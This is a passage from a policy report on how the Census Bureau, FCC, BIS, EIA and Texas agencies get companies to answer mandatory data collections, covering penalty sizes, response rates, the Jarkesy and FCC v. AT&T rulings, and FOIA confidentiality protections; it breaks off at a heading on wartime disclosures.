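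The FCC also decided that its 90-day deadline for resolving challenges doesn't apply to the Fabric. That reading is open to question because the statute sets the deadline for challenges to the information it lists, which includes information in the Fabric. But the 90 days start with a provider's final response, and the FCC no longer gives providers a chance to respond to Fabric challenges before it acts. None of the companies or groups that commented had addressed the point.

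Satellite providers report service at more than 99.7 percent of all locations, although trees or hills can block the signal at a particular house. The FCC considered making these providers submit data on their satellites and capacity with every filing, but decided against it because they already provide much of the information when they apply for licenses. The FCC can still request the data for a verification.

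Some changes the FCC has only proposed could matter more. It asked whether to combine the two 60-day periods for an individual's challenge into one, and whether to let companies restore lost coverage with less evidence. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, suggested making restoration automatic when a company seeks to restore less than 2 percent of the locations it reports in a state. A company reporting 500,000 locations in a state could then restore almost 10,000 without showing that it served any of them.

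The FCC also proposed to collect less data. It can fairly easily drop the requirement to report older 3G mobile coverage, because it created that requirement itself. Only 10 of 52 mobile providers still reported any 3G coverage in June 2025, although 3G was the only mobile broadband across about 74,000 square kilometers, mostly in Alaska. The FCC also wants to stop collecting data on fixed service slower than 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. But Congress ordered it to collect data from every broadband provider, so it had to ask whether the act lets it leave out the slower services.

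## How does the Census Bureau get businesses to answer?

The FCC publishes each provider's coverage claims, so residents and rival companies can help it find false ones. The law bars the Census Bureau from publishing any company's answers or using them for anything except statistics, so it can't get this kind of help. Its penalties are also weak. Even so, about two-thirds of the companies in its main annual surveys respond, largely because the bureau asks repeatedly and tries to make answering easy.

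### The census and the surveys between censuses

The bureau's power to question businesses comes from Title 13 of the U.S. Code. Section 131 requires the secretary of commerce, whose department includes the bureau, to take a census of manufacturing, mining and other businesses every five years, covering the previous year. The bureau took the latest of these economic censuses in 2023, for 2022, and will take the next in 2028, for 2027.

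Section 182 allows the secretary to run surveys for annual and other interim data on the subjects the census covers. Congress requires the census but only permits these surveys, so the White House budget office has less room to refuse the census than an annual survey.

Section 5 leaves the choice of questions to the secretary. The bureau can therefore add a question about a new technology without a new law, although the budget office must still approve it. The Broadband DATA Act, by contrast, prescribes even the download speed that a mobile carrier's map must show.

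### The size of the fines

Section 224 sets the penalties for companies. Anyone who "neglects or refuses" to answer fully and correctly faces a fine of up to $500, and anyone who willfully gives a false answer faces up to $10,000. The higher fine for lying makes sense, because the bureau can see that an answer is missing and estimate it, but a plausible false figure may be included in the published totals.

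The section applies to a company's owner, officials and agents, the person in charge, and that person's assistant. A prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that someone ignored the form on purpose, although the government must prove this when a company doesn't answer an industrial base survey from BIS.

The penalties used to be harsher. Notes printed with section 224 in the U.S. Code show that until 1976 a refusal could bring 60 days in jail and a false answer a year in prison. Before Congress combined several older laws in 1954, a company official who refused to answer questions about cotton faced a fine of at least $300 and up to a year in prison. The $500 maximum seems to date from a 1929 census law, and Congress has never raised it.

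However, a general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, raises the maximum. It sets default fines for each class of federal offense, and these replace a lower amount in an older statute unless that statute specifically opts out, which section 224 doesn't do. Since neither offense now carries a jail term, both belong to the lowest class, called infractions. The default maximum for an infraction is $5,000 for an individual and $10,000 for an organization:

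| Offense | Maximum in section 224 | Maximum for an individual under the general law | Maximum for an organization under the general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not answering | $500 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Willful false answer | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The same law has a much larger effect on BIS's surveys. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows up to a year in prison for willfully ignoring one, which puts the offense in a more serious class, with default maximum fines of $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization. The $10,000 fine printed in section 705 is therefore misleading, and the House bill that would raise it to $100,000 would change less than it appears to.

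### When a survey can carry penalties

The fines apply to the economic census automatically. Before they apply to a survey under section 182, the bureau must meet several conditions in section 225:

- The questions must be within the scope of the bureau's full censuses and of the same type.
- An authorized official must publish a determination, with reasons, that the information is needed for essential government functions, or that it would be of significant use to the public, business or industry and isn't publicly available elsewhere.
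- If the survey is new, the bureau must announce that it is considering it at least 30 days before asking for answers.
- The bureau can't take the survey more often than once a year.

The wording is unclear about whether the bureau must show that the data are unavailable elsewhere if it relies on the government's own needs. The bureau avoids the problem by asserting that all the conditions are met. In the Federal Register's *Current Mandatory Business Surveys* (2025), it determined that four surveys would serve the government, the public and industry, and that nobody else made the data publicly available.

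The bureau published its determination on September 4, 2026, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Mandates Three Key Business Surveys for 2026* (2026). By then, answers to one of the three surveys had been due since June 25, and another, which the bureau had planned to open in March or April, was scheduled to close that month. But section 225 applies the penalties "only after publication" of a determination, so a company accused of missing the June deadline could argue that it had committed no offense at the time. The bureau might reply that its 2025 determination still counted, or that the company was still refusing after September 4. Either argument might work, but publishing the notice in January would be easier.

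Because of the yearly limit, the bureau's monthly surveys of retailers, wholesalers and manufacturers are voluntary, as is its quarterly survey of service companies. The bureau corrects the results using the mandatory annual figures. For example, if a trade's estimated sales for a year were $102 billion based on the monthly surveys but $100 billion based on the annual survey, the bureau would lower the monthly estimates. The bureau can therefore publish timely estimates without relying entirely on the businesses that choose to answer.

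Congress can still make a more frequent survey mandatory by authorizing it in another part of Title 13, as it did for the bureau's Quarterly Financial Report on corporations. The bureau presumably doesn't regard the Business and Professional Classification Report, one of the three surveys in the 2026 determination, as more frequent than annual, because each business receives it only once, soon after registering as an employer. A company might question this because the bureau mails the survey every quarter.

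### The Annual Integrated Economic Survey

The Annual Integrated Economic Survey (AIES) is the largest of the mandatory surveys. It replaced seven surveys that had separately covered subjects such as retail trade, manufacturing and capital spending. A company in several industries could have received more than one of them.

The Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement A*, part of its application to the budget office, describes the version of the survey that companies received in 2026. The bureau asks about employment, revenue, operating expenses, capital spending, inventories and robotic equipment. It planned to send the survey to 358,750 companies and estimated that each would need 2 hours and 15 minutes on average to respond. At an accountant's wage, that time costs each company about $97. The bureau spends $31 million a year on the survey, or about $86 per company.

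The number of companies rose from 305,340 the year before, when the bureau used existing records instead of surveying some of its sample. That would explain why Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases Second Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026) gives about 350,000 companies for the earlier round, which covered 2024.

The bureau chooses companies from a list of several million employers. It always includes about 37,500 with complicated operations, such as a company that makes tools in one state and sells them in another, according to its *AIES Supporting Statement B*. It samples the rest by industry and region, and is more likely to choose companies with larger payrolls.

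Suppose the bureau samples one in twenty small machine shops in a region. Each sampled shop represents twenty, so the bureau multiplies its reported revenue by 20. If a shop doesn't answer, the bureau can estimate its revenue from tax records and what similar shops reported. But a company that the bureau includes every year represents only itself. If an unusual company of this kind doesn't answer, the bureau may have no similar company to base an estimate on.

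Since the 2026 collection, every company has answered a core set of questions, while only some have received the more detailed ones. This cut the average response time by 12 percent. The bureau also removed questions, including those on depreciable assets and software spending. Dennis Fixler, chief economist of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product, had encouraged the bureau to keep some of them. The Census Bureau replied that they did not directly affect the core inputs to that calculation and that it expected to go ahead with removing them.

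At the same time, the bureau added a question about spending on artificial intelligence. Sophia Brown-Heidenreich of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommended such a question in her comments, but the bureau had already planned to discuss the idea with companies in the summer of 2025. She also wanted the bureau to keep the question on software. A figure for AI spending may be hard to interpret without a figure for software spending, since a company that pays a single price for office software with an AI assistant may not know how much of it is for AI.

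The spending question fits fairly well within section 225, because the bureau has long asked companies what they spend on equipment and services. It would be harder to argue that a question about how a company tests its AI models is of the same type.

The AIES response rate for the 2023 survey year was about 63.6 percent, within the 50 to 70 percent range the bureau had expected from the older surveys. More than a third of the companies didn't provide enough data to count, even though the law required them to. At the same rate, about 130,000 companies would have failed to answer in 2026, far more than the government could realistically prosecute.

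The rate also counts every company equally. If most of the missing companies are small, they might account for much less than a third of the revenue. The bureau separately measures how much of each published total comes from reported data, which is a better guide to that total's accuracy.

### The Annual Business Survey

The Annual Business Survey (ABS) has more to do with technology. The bureau runs it with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the National Science Foundation. In 2026 they merged it with a survey of companies' research and development whose predecessors went back to 1953. One questionnaire now covers research spending, innovation, technology and the characteristics of business owners.

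The bureau planned to survey 222,000 businesses and 8,000 nonprofit organizations. Its February notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (Federal Register, 2026), put the average response time at 1 hour and 17 minutes. The time varies by company. An earlier estimate, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Census Bureau Tweaks Its Annual Survey of American Businesses* (2025), was 45 minutes for a typical respondent and 2 hours and 37 minutes for a company that had been in the research survey.

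The table compares the two main surveys as the bureau planned them for 2026.

| | Annual Integrated Economic Survey | Annual Business Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 358,750 | 230,000 |
| Main subjects | Revenue, payroll, expenses, investment | Research, innovation, technology, owners |
| Total hours | 807,188 | 295,858 |
| Response rate | 63.6 percent for 2023 | About 67 percent on average for the 2020–2023 surveys |

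The ABS response rate, from the Census Bureau's *OMB Supporting Stmt Part B*, predates the merger, so it doesn't show how the large research companies are responding to the new questionnaire. A future rate may also be a poor measure of how completely they answer, because a company that receives the full set of research questions needs to answer only two of them to count as a respondent for the research statistics. Those two cover its worldwide research expense and the research costs that others paid.

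The technology questions vary from year to year. In 2018 the bureau asked companies about their use of machine learning, machine vision and other forms of AI. The February notice for the 2026 survey mentions "critical and emerging technologies" without listing them, but a White House list under that name includes AI. According to PolicyRisk, the bureau changed two technology questions to cover the use and funding of cybersecurity and nuclear technology.

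The bureau is already proposing further changes to the ABS, and on October 22, 2026, it opened a 60-day comment period on them (Census State Data Centers, 2026). Companies can comment until about December 21, before the December 31 deadline for answering the newly merged survey.

### Reminders and account managers

For the AIES, the bureau gives companies at least 30 business days to answer and grants extensions on request. It sends a reminder before the due date and then, about once a month, emails companies that haven't answered. It can also send up to four letters and make telephone calls, some automated. This schedule ends in September, when the bureau closes the online form, and doesn't include referring anyone to prosecutors.

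Some companies receive their third reminder by certified mail, which is harder to overlook because someone has to sign for it. The receipt could also help the government in court, because under section 241 of Title 13 it counts as initial proof that the government made an official request.

The bureau has tested how much to emphasize the law. Before the first AIES, its researchers interviewed 24 people who had answered the older surveys. The interviewees said the most important details in the first letter were the due date, how to log in and whether the survey was mandatory. They also found it persuasive that their answers would help measure the economy. Mail often took a long time to reach the right person, and most interviewees preferred email.

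After that first survey, researchers interviewed people at 32 companies that had not responded. Many described technical problems, records that didn't match the questions, or too little time and staff. The researchers showed them a proposed letter from the department's lawyers and an experimental one for chief executives. The interviewees found the lawyers' letter "somewhat threatening" and likely to make a company react. They thought the other letter was more collaborative and that an executive would probably pass it to the right employee.

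If these companies are typical, many of those that don't answer are busy or confused rather than deliberately refusing. A fine might persuade a company to find the time, but it wouldn't help an employee who couldn't log in or find the right figure. Still, only 32 people took part, and companies that agree to an interview may be more cooperative than those that ignore the bureau altogether.

The bureau assigns account managers to selected large companies in the AIES and to about 500 leading research companies in the ABS. The *Survey Operations Plan for the Annual Business Survey* (Census Bureau, 2026) calls the account managers for research companies "very successful" at getting the largest ones to respond. Before the merger, the managers were to contact these companies individually to explain that the questions about research would arrive later than usual and on a different form.

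The Census Bureau has partly given up on getting answers from smaller companies. According to its *OMB Supporting Stmt Part A*, the bureau cut the 2025 ABS sample from 338,000 to 230,000, stopped telephoning companies that hadn't answered, and removed chronic nonrespondents from its mailings. Removing them saved money on letters that were unlikely to work, but it also meant that a company could get out of a mandatory survey by ignoring it for long enough.

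### Tax records and company books

Section 6 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code requires the bureau to use existing records instead of direct questions as far as possible. Congress has given it limited access to tax and Social Security files, including payroll and employment data. The bureau uses them to maintain its list of businesses, so it can find a new employer without waiting for the company to come forward. EIA had no comparable list of data centers when it started.

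But tax records can't replace the surveys. A tax return may combine labor and materials in a single figure for the cost of goods sold, and the tax authorities will accept it as long as the taxable income and the tax are correct. To measure what an industry spends on materials, the bureau needs every company to separate materials from labor in the same way.

Companies' books may not contain the figures the bureau asks for. Researchers interviewed 51 people about the first Annual Integrated Economic Survey, and many had trouble reporting revenue, expenses and employees separately for each location. A chain might know its total insurance bill but have no reason to divide it among its stores. The bureau says companies don't need to keep additional records for the survey, and it accepts estimates when book figures aren't available.

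The bureau also commissioned 31 interviews about online sales, which showed that companies often defined e-commerce by what they already recorded. For example, one wholesaler might count an order that a customer emailed to a salesperson, while another might leave it out. The bureau would then be adding up figures that measure different things, even if both companies answered honestly.

The Census Bureau built an online tool that let companies preview the AIES questions for their industry, but people struggled to choose the right industry code. After 23 test interviews, the bureau dropped the tool and planned to let companies preview their questions in the survey itself.

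For the merged ABS, the bureau planned up to 140 test interviews with companies from the old research survey. It had learned that some companies answered the same question differently from year to year, and that departments within a company sometimes disagreed about what a question meant.

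## Do penalties make companies comply, and can agencies still impose them?

The Census Bureau's $500 fine is the smallest in the four collections, but none of the four agencies often punishes companies for not answering.

| Collection | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial base surveys | $10,000 and a year in prison for willful refusal | A criminal court | BIS cited no prosecutions in its 2015 rule |
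| EIA surveys | $13,273 a day in civil penalties, or a $5,000 criminal fine for a willful violation | The Energy Department for civil penalties, though the Justice Department must sue if the company won't settle; a criminal court for the fine | Apparently little in recent decades |
| Broadband Data Collection | About $25,000 per violation or per day for most providers, and about ten times as much for common carriers such as telephone companies | The FCC, but only a court can make a company pay | Nine fines proposed in September 2024, and at least two settlements that year |
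| Census business surveys | $500 for not answering, $10,000 for a willful false answer | A criminal court | The follow-up schedule for the largest survey doesn't include referrals to prosecutors |

The table lists the criminal fines set by each agency's own statute. The general sentencing law raises some of them, to as much as $200,000 for a company that willfully ignores BIS.

The government also has to be careful about which companies it prosecutes. In *United States v. Steele* (1972), a federal appeals court reversed a Hawaii man's conviction for refusing to answer the 1970 census because the government had singled out people who publicly opposed the census. An agency that singled out its most vocal corporate critic for prosecution might face the same defense.

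### Does a legal duty raise response?

The clearest evidence comes from households. The American Community Survey, which replaced the census long form, asks a sample of households about subjects such as income, housing and commuting. Answering is mandatory, but in 2003 the Census Bureau tested a voluntary version at Congress's direction. In March and April it told a sample of households that answering was voluntary, and it compared their response with response under the mandatory rules. The bureau mailed a form, telephoned households that didn't return it, and then visited a sample of those it still hadn't reached.

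Mail response fell by more than 20 percentage points when the survey was voluntary. The overall response rate fell by only about four points, because interviewers got answers by phone or in person from many households that hadn't responded by mail. But interviewers are expensive, and the bureau estimated that a voluntary survey would cost at least $59 million more a year to stay equally reliable.

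The statute sets a fine of only $100 for a household that doesn't answer, and the government almost never tries to collect it. The extra responses therefore probably came much more from telling people that the law required an answer than from fear of the fine.

A legal duty to respond could matter more to an ordinary company than to a household. A household can decide in a minute whether to fill in a form, but a company's form may pass through several departments, and an employee may need a reason, such as a legal duty, to spend hours on it. But a large company with something to hide has lawyers who can find out how rarely the government prosecutes.

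Mandatory business surveys get higher response rates than voluntary ones. About 64 percent of companies answered the mandatory Annual Integrated Economic Survey for 2023, and the Annual Business Survey, also mandatory, averaged about 67 percent. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a voluntary Census Bureau survey of current business conditions, has generally had a response rate under 25 percent. EIA's early voluntary study of data centers had a response rate of 18 percent.

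The difference of about 40 points between the Census Bureau's surveys probably overstates the effect of the law. The bureau has months to pursue companies for the annual surveys, but only about two weeks to collect each round of the voluntary one. In a fair test, the bureau would send the same form and reminders to two random groups of companies and tell only one that the law required an answer.

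### Three requests to data centers in Texas

Texas legally requires data centers to answer a water survey but has hardly enforced the requirement. The Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, surveys water users every January. Its *Water Use Survey* quotes the statute that requires recipients to respond. A company that doesn't respond commits a Class C misdemeanor, can't get funding from the board, and can't obtain or renew certain state water permits. The fine is at most $500, according to KSST Radio (2025), which also reported that the board had not disclosed whether anyone had paid one.

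In 2024 the board sent the survey to about 70 data centers, and 18 answered. In January 2026 it sent the survey to 341. About 17 percent had responded by a legislative hearing in June, according to Texas Public Radio's *Most data centers won't share data about water use with Texas lawmakers* (2026). Inside Climate News' *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators* reports that after more reminders, the response rate had reached 30 percent, or about 100 facilities, by August 26.

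The board can't prosecute anyone, because that is up to local prosecutors. Its planning director, Temple McKinnon, told state senators that the board only collects the answers and knows which companies haven't responded, according to Inside Climate News. Losing access to water permits may not be much of a penalty for data centers either. Of those that answered, 98 percent bought their water from public systems, so few would need a permit of their own.

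Some of the companies may never have seen the survey. Texas has no complete list of data center operators, and officials weren't sure they had the right addresses. A low response rate can reflect poor records as well as weak penalties. When a company doesn't answer, the board estimates its water use from city water sales, earlier reports and commercial databases.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates electricity, ran a separate survey with the board from April 2 to May 28. They asked about cooling and electricity as well as water. Martinez (2026) reported in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* that 28 companies had answered for 92 facilities by the June hearing. The agencies reopened the survey for ten days in July and ended up with 155 respondents, about a quarter of which were not data centers.

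News reports in June said that fewer than a third of companies had answered the commission's survey. That figure is uncertain because it isn't clear how many companies the commission asked. Texas Standard's *Texas asked data centers to report their water use* compares the 92 facilities with the 341 data centers on the water board's list, which would give a response rate of 27 percent. But the 92 included cryptocurrency mines and facilities at various stages of development.

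The commission's survey was voluntary, according to Inside Climate News. A provision in the state budget had directed the commission to conduct the study, but that didn't necessarily oblige companies to respond. Governor Greg Abbott nevertheless cited data centers' failure "to comply" with it as a reason for a much tougher inquiry in an August 3 letter released by his office.

In the letter, Abbott told the commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection. Projects that failed to comply would not be connected. ERCOT then divided the audit into two parts with different legal force.

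ERCOT uses the first part to check whether projects of at least 75 megawatts qualify for Batch Zero, a joint study of connection requests from about 300 projects. If a company doesn't answer or gives materially false information, its project loses its eligibility, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). ERCOT then stops considering the request, without needing a court to fine the company.

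ERCOT also asks projects of at least 25 megawatts about their effects on the community, such as noise and water use. Gibson Dunn, a law firm, told clients in mid-August that these answers would be mandatory too. But another firm, Holland & Knight (2026), reports that on August 19 regulators conceded to a House committee that they had no explicit authority over these subjects and would rely on voluntary statements. A developer might still answer, because refusing could put a billion-dollar project at risk if the governor carried out the threat.

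| Request | Is answering mandatory? | What a company risks by not answering | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Use Survey | Yes, by statute | A fine of up to $500, board funding and some water permits | 30 percent of 341 by August 26 |
| Joint survey on water and power | No | No penalty | 155 respondents after it reopened |
| ERCOT eligibility check | Yes, to remain in Batch Zero | Its place in the study | Audit due to finish in December |
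| ERCOT community questions | Disputed | Possibly its grid connection | Audit due to finish in December |

*ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reported the start of the audit in September. If nearly all the data centers answer, that would suggest companies care much more about a grid connection than about a misdemeanor charge. It would not show that ERCOT could get the same response from data centers that are already running and don't need anything from it.

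Texas officials have asked for a stronger law. The commission and ERCOT recommended that the legislature require data centers to register with them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*. Registration would at least give the state a list of data centers to contact. Senators also discussed making companies answer the water survey before they could get a water connection.

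### When refusing is cheaper

A company that cares only about money does better by refusing if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is less than the cost of answering. That cost includes staff time and any harm from revealing the information.

Suppose a company is spending $10 billion on a computing cluster and receives a form on which to report how many chips it will install and when. Filling in the form takes $1,000 of staff time. The company thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its answer will leak, and that a leak would cost it $1 million because suppliers would know how badly it needed their equipment. The risk of a leak therefore adds an expected cost of $10,000, for a total of $11,000.

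The table shows how likely the company must think it is to pay the fine before answering becomes cheaper.

| Fine | If the form asks for nothing secret | If secrecy is worth $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | Refusing is always cheaper | Refusing is always cheaper |
| $10,000 | 10 percent | Refusing is always cheaper |
| $15,000 | 7 percent | 73 percent |
| $13,273 a day for a year | 0.02 percent | 0.2 percent |

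The daily penalty works best because the total, about $4.8 million, keeps growing while the company refuses to answer. But a company certain that answering would cost it $1 million would answer only if its chance of paying that penalty were above about one in five. Compared with that $1 million, the three smaller fines would be at most a minor expense.

This calculation is incomplete, because it implies that almost no company would answer the Census Bureau, and about two-thirds do. Many companies obey the law without working out whether doing so saves them money, and most of what the bureau asks for isn't very secret. The calculation better predicts how a company with a valuable secret and a large legal department will behave.

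A company that pays a fine must still provide the data if the government can get a court order. If the company defies the order, a judge can hold it in contempt and keep increasing the amount it owes until it complies. A $10,000 fine backed by a court order may therefore be more effective than a $100,000 fine without one, provided the agency is willing to go to court.

BIS's statute is the only one of the four that threatens prison for not answering. A company can absorb a $10,000 fine, but it can't serve a prison sentence for the executive who signs the refusal. It would be fairly easy to prove that the refusal was willful if the executive received a clear letter, consulted a lawyer and then decided not to answer.

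Contracts can add to the pressure to comply, because loan agreements and government contracts often require a company to obey the law. A deliberate violation could put far more money at risk than the fine. A lender is unlikely to call in a large loan over one missing survey, but the company's lawyers would have to explain the refusal if the lender asked.

Reputation matters most to companies that need something from the public or from officials. At the June hearing in Texas, the committee's chairman publicly named two companies that had declined to testify. Companies may also worry about their regulator. AT&T and Verizon told the Supreme Court that carriers are reluctant to defy a penalty order from the agency that oversees most of their business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). A government agency would have less of this leverage over a developer with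 no regulator of its own.

### Jarkesy and the telephone carriers

An agency may no longer be able to impose a fine on its own, even one large enough to make a company comply. The Seventh Amendment gives people the right to a jury in civil "Suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, therefore couldn't impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own hearings.

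The Court gave most weight to the penalty, because civil penalties punish wrongdoing, which was traditionally a job for courts with juries. Securities fraud also closely resembled the kind of fraud for which people could sue in the 18th century. Agencies can still decide cases about what the Court calls public rights, such as immigration, tax collection and government benefits, but the Court refused to extend this exception to fraud. It has never fully defined the exception, which left many other agencies unsure whether their penalties were valid. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes.

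The telephone companies soon used the ruling to challenge FCC penalties. They had sold access to customers' locations through intermediaries, and a Missouri sheriff obtained location data by uploading irrelevant documents instead of a warrant or similar authorization. In 2024 the FCC ordered T-Mobile to pay about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint, by then part of T-Mobile, $12 million. The companies paid and appealed, arguing that they should have had a jury trial.

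The appeals courts disagreed about whether the chance of a later jury trial makes an FCC penalty lawful. Under the Communications Act, a company that doesn't pay can wait for the Justice Department to sue, and the government must then prove its case anew at trial. The Fifth Circuit canceled AT&T's penalty. It compared the FCC's claim to a traditional negligence suit and thought the trial came too late because the FCC had already "adjudged guilt, and levied punishment." The Second Circuit upheld Verizon's penalty, and the D.C. Circuit upheld T-Mobile's and Sprint's, both because a company could insist on a jury trial by refusing to pay.

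The Supreme Court sided with the FCC on June 4, 2026, by a vote of 8 to 1. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Seventh Amendment requires a chance at a jury before a company's obligations become final, but not at every earlier stage. An FCC order leaves that chance open for several reasons:

- The FCC can't seize a company's money or property to collect the penalty.
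- The company owes no interest or extra penalty if it doesn't pay.
- The FCC can't hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment.
- At trial, "it is as if the Commission never found any facts at all."

By contrast, the SEC could take its penalties out of a person's wages without a jury ever deciding whether that person had broken the law.

The carriers had also argued that they could not realistically wait for a trial, since the order would damage their reputations and the trial might never happen. Roberts replied that an indictment can damage a reputation too, even if prosecutors later drop the case. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment but dissented. He would have refunded the carriers' money because they had paid it believing they had to.

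### A victory that makes small fines harder to collect

The FCC can still issue these orders, but companies now know for certain that they can ignore them until the government sues. This matters more for small fines. If an internet provider refuses to pay $30,000 for two missed broadband filings, the Justice Department has five years to decide whether to sue, and a jury trial could easily cost the government more than it would recover.

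This lowers the chance of paying a fine in the earlier calculation. A company that thought it had a 75 percent chance of paying a $15,000 fine would have answered the form. If it now thinks the Justice Department would take only one such case in ten, its expected fine falls to $1,500, and refusing is cheaper even if secrecy is worth only $1,000.

The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may refuse to pay and wait, but notes that some commentators think the Justice Department's workload would grow only slightly. Litigation is expensive for companies too, and a small provider might rather pay $15,000 than hire lawyers for a trial. The FCC can still remove a company's unsupported coverage claims from its map, and it can consider the facts behind an unpaid fine in a later case if the company has a chance to dispute them.

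The other three collections are less vulnerable to a challenge under Jarkesy. BIS and the Census Bureau can punish violators only through a criminal court, so neither depends on the kind of in-house hearing the Court rejected in that case. EIA's civil penalties are probably safe too, because the Justice Department must go to court if a company won't settle. A company might still object if a judge relied on the Energy Department's findings instead of letting a jury decide the facts.

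The Regulatory Review's *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (2026) calls the FCC's victory narrow because few statutes work like the Communications Act. Under most others, a court decides only whether the agency had enough evidence for its findings, not whether the findings were right. The Supreme Court may soon say more about these other statutes. On November 10, 2026, it heard arguments over whether the Labor Department can itself decide claims for penalties and back wages against a farm that employed temporary foreign workers. The justices appeared divided, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026).

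### What this means for a new reporting law

Congress could copy the FCC's procedure, which the Court has now approved. The agency would investigate, hear the company's side and propose a penalty, and a jury would decide the case if the company refused to pay. To stay close to the ruling, the law would have to bar the agency from charging interest on unpaid penalties or using an unpaid order against the company elsewhere.

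The main weakness of that design is that it depends on the Justice Department, which may have more urgent cases. Congress could let the reporting agency bring its own lawsuits, an option the Congressional Research Service also raises. The agency would then need money for trial lawyers, which a small statistical office wouldn't normally have. Congress might instead let a company choose between an agency hearing and a federal court. The AT&T ruling gives this approach some support, but the Court hasn't ruled on it directly.

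An agency that penalizes companies without any of these safeguards would risk losing in court. It might argue that a case over an unfiled government form is nothing like an 18th-century lawsuit and belongs in the public rights exception. That argument seems stronger for a missing report than for a false one, which looks more like fraud. Even for missing reports, it could fail if the Court narrows the exception in the Labor Department case.

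Daily penalties need particular care. In the AT&T case, the Court stressed that a company could wait for trial without its debt growing. If a penalty for not reporting grew by thousands of dollars a day during the wait, a company could argue that it had no real choice but to comply. The Supreme Court left a similar question open in the Morton Salt case in 1950. Congress could reduce the problem by letting a company ask a judge early whether it has to report, and pausing the penalty while the judge decides.

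A court order to report raises much less difficulty. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury for the kinds of money claims that courts of law used to hear, but injunctions came from separate courts that had no juries. A judge sitting without a jury can therefore order a company to hand over its data. An agency that wants the information more than the money could ask for the order first and seek penalties later. To do this quickly, it would need a statute that clearly requires the report and lets the agency go straight to court.

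## How well has the government kept companies' data confidential?

A company with a valuable secret may accept a fine rather than risk a leak, so an agency gets better answers if companies trust it to keep their answers confidential. The best-documented breaches happened inside the government, when departments fighting a war or enforcing the law wanted answers companies had given to statisticians.

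### Three protections

An agency that promises confidentiality may offer any of three protections. An exemption from public release keeps a company's data from people who file FOIA requests, such as journalists and rival companies. Immunity from legal process keeps the data from people with subpoenas, including prosecutors, regulators and opponents in a lawsuit. A restriction to statistical use stops the government from using the data against the company that provided it.

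| Collection | Exempt from public release? | Immune from legal process? | Statistical use only? | Who may waive the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census business surveys | Yes | Yes, including the company's own copy | Yes | The company, for its own copy |
| EIA surveys with a CIPSEA pledge | Yes | At EIA, in effect, but the law doesn't mention the company's copy | Yes | The company |
| Other EIA surveys | Only trade secrets and confidential business data | No | No | The company, though EIA must share answers with other agencies that ask |
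| Industrial base surveys | Yes, under section 705 | Not expressly | No | The under secretary who heads BIS |
| Broadband subscriber counts | Usually, as confidential business data | No | No | The company, or the FCC if it finds a strong enough reason |

The Census Bureau gives companies' data the strongest protection. Section 9 of Title 13 bars the Bureau's officials from using an answer for anything but statistics, publishing data that would identify a company, or letting anyone except sworn staff see an individual report. An employee who discloses a report can go to prison for up to five years.

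Even this protection covers only the census form, not the facts reported on it. A regulator barred from seeing a paper manufacturer's census report can still ask the company how much paper it sold, if the regulator has its own authority to ask.

### What FOIA exempts

Two of FOIA's nine exemptions matter most to companies that answer surveys. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, if that statute either gives the agency no choice but to withhold them or sets particular criteria for withholding. The Supreme Court held in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982) that section 9 of Title 13 qualifies, and that the section also keeps raw census data out of civil lawsuits. An agency using exemption 3 has to show only that the statute covers the record, not that release would hurt anyone.

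To qualify under exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act, a statute passed since 2009 must cite the exemption by its section number. If Congress wrote only that companies' reports "shall be confidential," those companies might have to rely on exemption 4.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Under a test from a 1974 appeals court decision, an agency that wanted to withhold information it had compelled a company to report generally had to show that releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm. In 2001, EIA told power companies that a negative effect alone wasn't enough and that the company had to face actual competition. A utility with a local monopoly would have struggled to meet that test.

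In 2006 the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, asked the FCC for Form 477 data showing which companies offered broadband in each ZIP code. The FCC refused, and the dispute went to court. In 2007 a federal district court in Washington agreed with the FCC that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. Within a decade the FCC was publishing each company's coverage by census block, which is usually much smaller than a ZIP code. Either the harm had been exaggerated or the FCC had decided that the public benefit outweighed it.

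The Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamp payments. The department lost at trial and chose not to appeal, so a grocery trade group took over the case. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that nothing in FOIA's wording required substantial competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is necessary.

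This makes exemption 4 much easier to use, but a company must still have kept the information private. A cloud provider that announces the size of a cluster to attract investors can't reasonably call the same number confidential on a government form. Since a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency must also foresee harm to an interest that exemption 4 protects before it can withhold a record under the exemption, and judges disagree about how much the agency must prove.

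### The wartime disclosures

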